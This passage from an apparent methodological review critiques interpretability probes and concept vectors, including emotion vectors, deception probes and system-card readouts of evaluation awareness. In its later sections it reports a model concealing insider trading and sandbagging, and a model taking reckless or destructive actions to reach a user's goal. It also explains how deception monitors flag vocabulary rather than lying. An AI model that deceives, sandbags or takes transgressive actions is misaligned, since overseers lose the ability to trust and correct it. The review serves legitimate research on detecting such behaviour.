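In one case from another dataset, the undivided vector had a purity score of 0.504, higher than the 0.438 average for its parts. The undivided vector steered towards a single narrow topic, although the source texts covered many. A high purity score therefore means that a vector has a consistent effect, but the vector may still miss most of the concept the researcher meant to capture.

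Both measures also favor vectors that track words. One medical direction has the description 'Frequent use of the word "patients"'. If such a vector put "patients" into every answer, the judge could name the same concept each time, and the embeddings could all shift in the same direction. The vector would then look purer than a vector for illness that led to a different disease in each answer. Eight of the 14 medical directions that passed the filter have descriptions that mention terminology, jargon or the use of a word. The method can separate one kind of vocabulary from another, but its purity scores can't show whether a direction represents anything beyond vocabulary.

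A consistent direction can also have the wrong name. Suppose a researcher asks a model for evil answers and it writes speeches for a gloomy stage villain. The resulting vector might represent dread or theatrical language, and steering with it could still produce text that a judge calls evil. The researcher could test this by comparing how gloomy but harmless texts and cruel requests in polite office prose score on the vector. If the gloomy texts scored higher, "dread" would be a better name for it.

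## Readings on natural text and in working models

Researchers wrote or selected most of the texts in the experiments so far to show a concept or leave it out. Web pages and chat logs weren't written for that purpose, so a vector that responds only to quirks of its source stories should respond little to them. But their wording is also uncontrolled. Angry people often use angry words, so a vector that responds to their messages may be tracking the words rather than the anger.

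Looking only at the highest-scoring passages makes this problem worse. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 angry passages, 100 of which contain anger words. If anger and anger words each add 1 to a passage's score, those 100 passages score 2 and the other 900 score 1, so a researcher who reads the top 100 sees only passages with anger words. A vector that responded only to the words would produce much the same list.

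### Searching a corpus

Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion vectors over documents from four public sources, including real conversations with chatbots, and showed snippets with the strongest readings. These snippets illustrate the emotions the vectors are meant to represent. A vector can fail this check. Hollowell notes that one of their other probes, for a character's long-term emotional state, gave its strongest readings on passages with little recognisable emotion, which they attributed to overfitting.

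Scherbakov and colleagues searched more systematically, using 128,000 opening exchanges from chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from web pages. They computed the cosine between each token's activation and a concept vector, then gave the text a score of

q₇₅ + 1.5q₉₀ + 2q₉₅ + 2.5q₉₉

where q₉₀ is the value below which 90% of the text's cosines lie, and so on. The score favours short, strong passages. A text with a cosine of 0.1 at every token scores 0.7. A text with 0.3 at 6% of its tokens and 0 elsewhere scores 1.35, although its average is only 0.018. One outburst in a long text therefore outranks a mood that runs through all of it.

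For each concept and each antagonist, they kept the 128 highest-scoring texts from each source. In each text, they marked the five tokens with the largest cosines, positive or negative, along with up to three neighbours on each side. A judge model received the whole text, the names of the concept and its antagonist, and a description of the contrast. It scored each marked span 2 if its "wording or meaning" matched the intended side, 1 if unsure, and 0 otherwise. A text passed if at least one span for the intended side scored 2.

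All 1,036 pairs had at least one verified example in each of the three model families. A judge that accepted 2% of texts at random would probably also have found one for every pair. Each pair had about 512 candidates across the two sources, counting both sides, so the chance of finding no example for a given pair would have been 0.98⁵¹², or about 0.00003. A more impressive result is that 920 to 953 pairs had at least 64 examples in a single source, where random acceptance at 2% would give about five.

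Between 49% and 54% of the candidates passed, but far fewer of the spans may have been correct. If a text has five spans for the intended side, and each independently has a 13% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. The pass rate also needs a baseline, such as the share of texts that pass when the marked tokens come from a random direction. The judge knew which concept to look for and may have found it in spans where an uninformed reader would not.

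The judging rule can't separate a concept from its vocabulary, because a span can pass just by containing matching words. For the pair about admitting and hiding errors, "I'm sorry" could be enough. This hardly matters for formality and casualness, one of the contrasts with the most examples, because word choice is a large part of formality, but it matters more for honesty. Scherbakov and colleagues could search the same corpora with the word-count vectors that separated their English stories well. If those vectors found nearly as many verified examples, the original search would be little evidence that the activation vectors track more than words.

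The search also says nothing about missed examples. A quietly dishonest answer that ranks 5,000th never reaches the judge.

### A replication on an open model

Hollowell's replication, from September 2026, tests the emotion vectors on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories from the original prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them. None used the emotion's name, and Hollowell judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

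Hollowell then compared each vector's readings on its own stories with its readings on 47,274 ordinary documents. Readings were higher on the stories for all 171 vectors, by at least 1.01 standard deviations of the ordinary readings and by a median of 2.08. If ordinary readings follow a normal distribution, about 2% of them are more than 2.08 standard deviations above their average, or about 470,000 tokens in a corpus of 25.1 million.

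The comparison favours the vectors, because each was tested on the stories it came from. Claude's fiction also differs from ordinary documents in style. Comparing each emotion's stories with new stories about other emotions would avoid both problems. The gap was widest for "playful", "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy", and narrowest for general distress, such as "troubled" and "upset". Hollowell suggests that distress language is common in ordinary text, which would raise the readings there.

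The 20 highest-scoring documents for each vector are better evidence against simple name detection. Only 148 of these 3,420 documents, about 4%, contain the emotion's name as a whole word. A document can therefore score highly without the name, although the vectors could still be responding to related words, such as "terror" for "terrified".

Hollowell tested how much of the vectors' arrangement was already present in the words by rebuilding the vectors from the model's starting vectors for the same stories, before any layer had processed them. The table compares the rebuilt vectors with those from layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

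| | Starting vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Main axis, correlation with ratings of pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second axis, correlation with ratings of arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

An average over the stories' words recovers much of the arrangement by pleasantness and nearly all of the similarity between "afraid" and "scared". Arousal, which separates excited or furious states from calm or gloomy ones, mostly emerges in later layers. Even there it isn't very stable. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the second axis had a median correlation with arousal of only 0.43.

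Hollowell also reports that emotions with similar vectors have similar readings on natural text. Across all pairs of emotions, the cosine between two vectors had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely their readings rose and fell together. This is weaker support than it appears. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the readings on two vectors u and v would be

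(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is their cosine. Real activations don't vary so evenly, but two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give similar readings on almost any text, whatever they represent.

Successful replication may also depend on keeping the original method. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotion vectors across five families of small models. With the same method throughout, the relations between the emotions were similar across families, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. In two models, Jeong also built vectors from text the models generated. Changing settings such as the layer, the reading position and the number of prompts then reduced the agreement to between 0.02 and 0.03.

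### Why the brightest token can mislead

Researchers often illustrate a vector by colouring the tokens where its readings are high. Sofroniew and colleagues highlight tokens with readings above the dataset's 90th percentile. By definition, a tenth of all tokens pass this threshold, even for a random direction, so only the location of the highlights is informative.

Of the vectors in Hollowell's replication that peaked on tokens without content, 36 peaked on numerals, 23 on punctuation marks or other symbols, 20 on whitespace and 11 on function words such as "the". The other 81 vectors peaked on content words, but Hollowell didn't sort those words into relevant and irrelevant. Random directions peaked on tokens without content 66% of the time, more often than the replication's vectors did. Some of the problem therefore comes from looking at extreme readings in this corpus, whichever vector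 is used.

The numerals come from the chatbot conversations, which replace people's names with codes. In a joyful passage such as "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the peak falls on the "1", which does not itself express joy. Eight of ten vectors for joyful emotions peak on the same digit in the same conversation.

Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and the readings peaked on contractions such as "couldn't" and on references to figures or other works. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both emotions. Showing only a few well-chosen snippets would hide such failures.

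The strongest readings also blur distinctions between emotions. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear vectors give 320 entries but only 72 different peak tokens. "Frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell compares the whole group to a single detector of a racing heart. Such a detector would respond to fear that shows in the body, and perhaps to the words for it, but would do little to distinguish panic from unease.

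A high reading on a token with little meaning of its own is not necessarily an error. Hollowell cites Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models gather some information about sentiment at punctuation marks and names. A researcher can test whether a word such as "furious" caused a high reading at a later full stop by replacing the word and measuring how the reading changes.

Scherbakov and colleagues gave their judge the tokens around each peak, so it could accept a span whose peak was a comma next to an apology. Their search is therefore less likely to reject a span because its peak is misplaced, but readers can't tell from an accepted span which token carried the concept. Displays would be more informative if they averaged the readings over sentences and included passages drawn at random from the whole range of scores.

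### Agents, jailbreaks and chains of thought

Scherbakov and colleagues also took readings while models worked on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, for example because a test contradicted the specification. They ran each of three models 32 times on each of two tasks. The reading for fear rose during the task in all three models. In Qwen3 8B, the readings for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose when the model ran the tests and fell when it next wrote to a file.

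The rise in fear is consistent with either a growing response to failure or an accumulation of error messages. The readings come only from tokens the model wrote, but attention can carry information from the test results into those readings. To help separate the two explanations, a control task could produce equally long logs that contain the words "error" and "failed" but report steady progress. The alternation in Qwen may come from format, since a command to run tests looks different from the contents of a file.

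In their jailbreak experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues also compared readings just before the reply to a harmful request, with and without the attacker's string of tokens. The string moved the readings towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". Because the request was the same and the string contained no readable vocabulary for these concepts, ordinary word cues in the input can't easily explain the change. The coming reply could still explain it, because an attacker chooses the string to make the model comply, and the activation may represent the opening words of a compliant answer. Scherbakov and colleagues also showed only the concepts that moved most out of 1,036, and some large shifts are likely in such a big set.

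The reasoning test used 198 difficult science questions and 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3 8B's readings moved sharply from uncertainty to confidence near the end when its answer was correct, but continued to indicate uncertainty when it was wrong. This difference could help predict errors even if the vectors only follow words such as "maybe" and "wait". To show that the activations add information beyond those words, the readings would have to predict errors better than a count of the words does.

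### Deception in realistic scenarios

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their deception probes as an alarm for when Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or sandbagged. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger the alarm, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

A 1% false-alarm rate is still high if deception is rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

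The ordinary chats were also easy negatives, because they had nothing to do with deception. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), says that the probe may partly detect "deception-related" text rather than actual deception. It also reports that the probe sometimes flagged the model's honest confessions to an earlier deception. A confession uses the vocabulary of deception without the intent to deceive, much as "a furious pace" in the anger tests uses the vocabulary of anger without the emotion. The false-alarm rate on confessions, fraud reports and crime fiction would be a better test of whether the probe responds to vocabulary than the rate on ordinary chat.

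Probes trained on different data had different weaknesses. A probe trained on role-played lies separated honest from deceptive responses well, but it didn't separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat. The researchers applied another probe to the activations after adding the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". It separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The added words were the same every time, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. But the two groups of responses also differed in topic, so this result doesn't show that the probe detected lying.

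Apollo Research also reports a text-only baseline, in which GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. It did about as well as the best probes, even though the researchers had put more work into the probes, so the text was enough to identify most of the lies. The researchers say they are especially curious about cases where the transcript doesn't reveal the deception, which would be a much better test of what activations add.

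Later results add to this doubt. The standard probe in Natarajan and colleagues' study often flagged harmless fiction, and Kumar's probes lost much of their accuracy when the writing style changed.

### Readouts in system cards

Developers have begun to use activations to interpret transcripts of their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports on the model's abilities and risks. It has sections on measuring the model's unstated awareness of being tested, on inhibiting the internal representations of that awareness, and on emotion probes.

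According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic flagged training transcripts with unusually high activations and used an earlier version of the model as a verbalizer. The summary warns that the verbalizer may invent things, but says that Anthropic treats a concept as well supported when the verbalizer mentions it at many positions. Repetition makes a random invention less likely, but it doesn't rule out a word cue, because attention can copy the same word to all those positions. If a prompt contains the word "test", ten descriptions that mention testing may all come from that word.

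The emotion probes come from the same kind of stories as Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors, according to another summary, *Emotion Probes*. *Section 5*, a summary of the card's chapter on model welfare, reports that Anthropic used the probes when asking the model about its own circumstances and during deployment. Sofroniew and colleagues found that such vectors follow the emotion that matters at the current point in the text and don't persistently track the feelings of any one character, including the assistant. A high reading for sadness when the model answers a question about being replaced could therefore reflect the subject of the question. Asking about a colleague's replacement in the same words would help show whether it does.

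The chapter summary also cites a correlation between the model's stated preferences and its emotion readings. Sofroniew and colleagues had found one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reading for "blissful" on an activity's description correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred that activity. One of the least preferred activities was helping someone "defraud elderly people of their savings". A list of pleasant and unpleasant words might also predict many of these preferences, and would be an easy baseline to add.

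Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic states that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If the instructions contained a prohibition, a readout for rule-breaking might respond to the prohibition itself rather than to the violation. One could check this by giving an agent the instruction "Do not delete anything in folder A" and comparing its activations when it deletes a file from folder A with those when it deletes one from folder B. The prohibition would be the same in both cases, but only the first deletion would violate it.

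For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of behavioural tests. A judge then scored the model's awareness of being tested from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a score of 6 or more means the interpretability readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 had such scores in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

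cheema objects that the card leaves the prevalence of this awareness unclear and gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. The second point matters because a judge can find a plausible connection between a readout and a choice even if the model would have chosen the same without it. Suppressing the representation and repeating the test would measure the effect on behaviour, though not whether the representation stands for being tested or for test-like wording.

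Devbunova found that a probe for tests classified nearly all ordinary requests as tests once they looked like benchmark questions, so the wording needs its own control. Anthropic could apply the same scoring to real requests, both as users wrote them and rewritten in the style of its behavioural tests. If the rewritten requests scored at least 6 much more often than the originals, part of the 43% would probably come from style. Real requests wouldn't give a perfect baseline, because a model can also mistake real use for a test.
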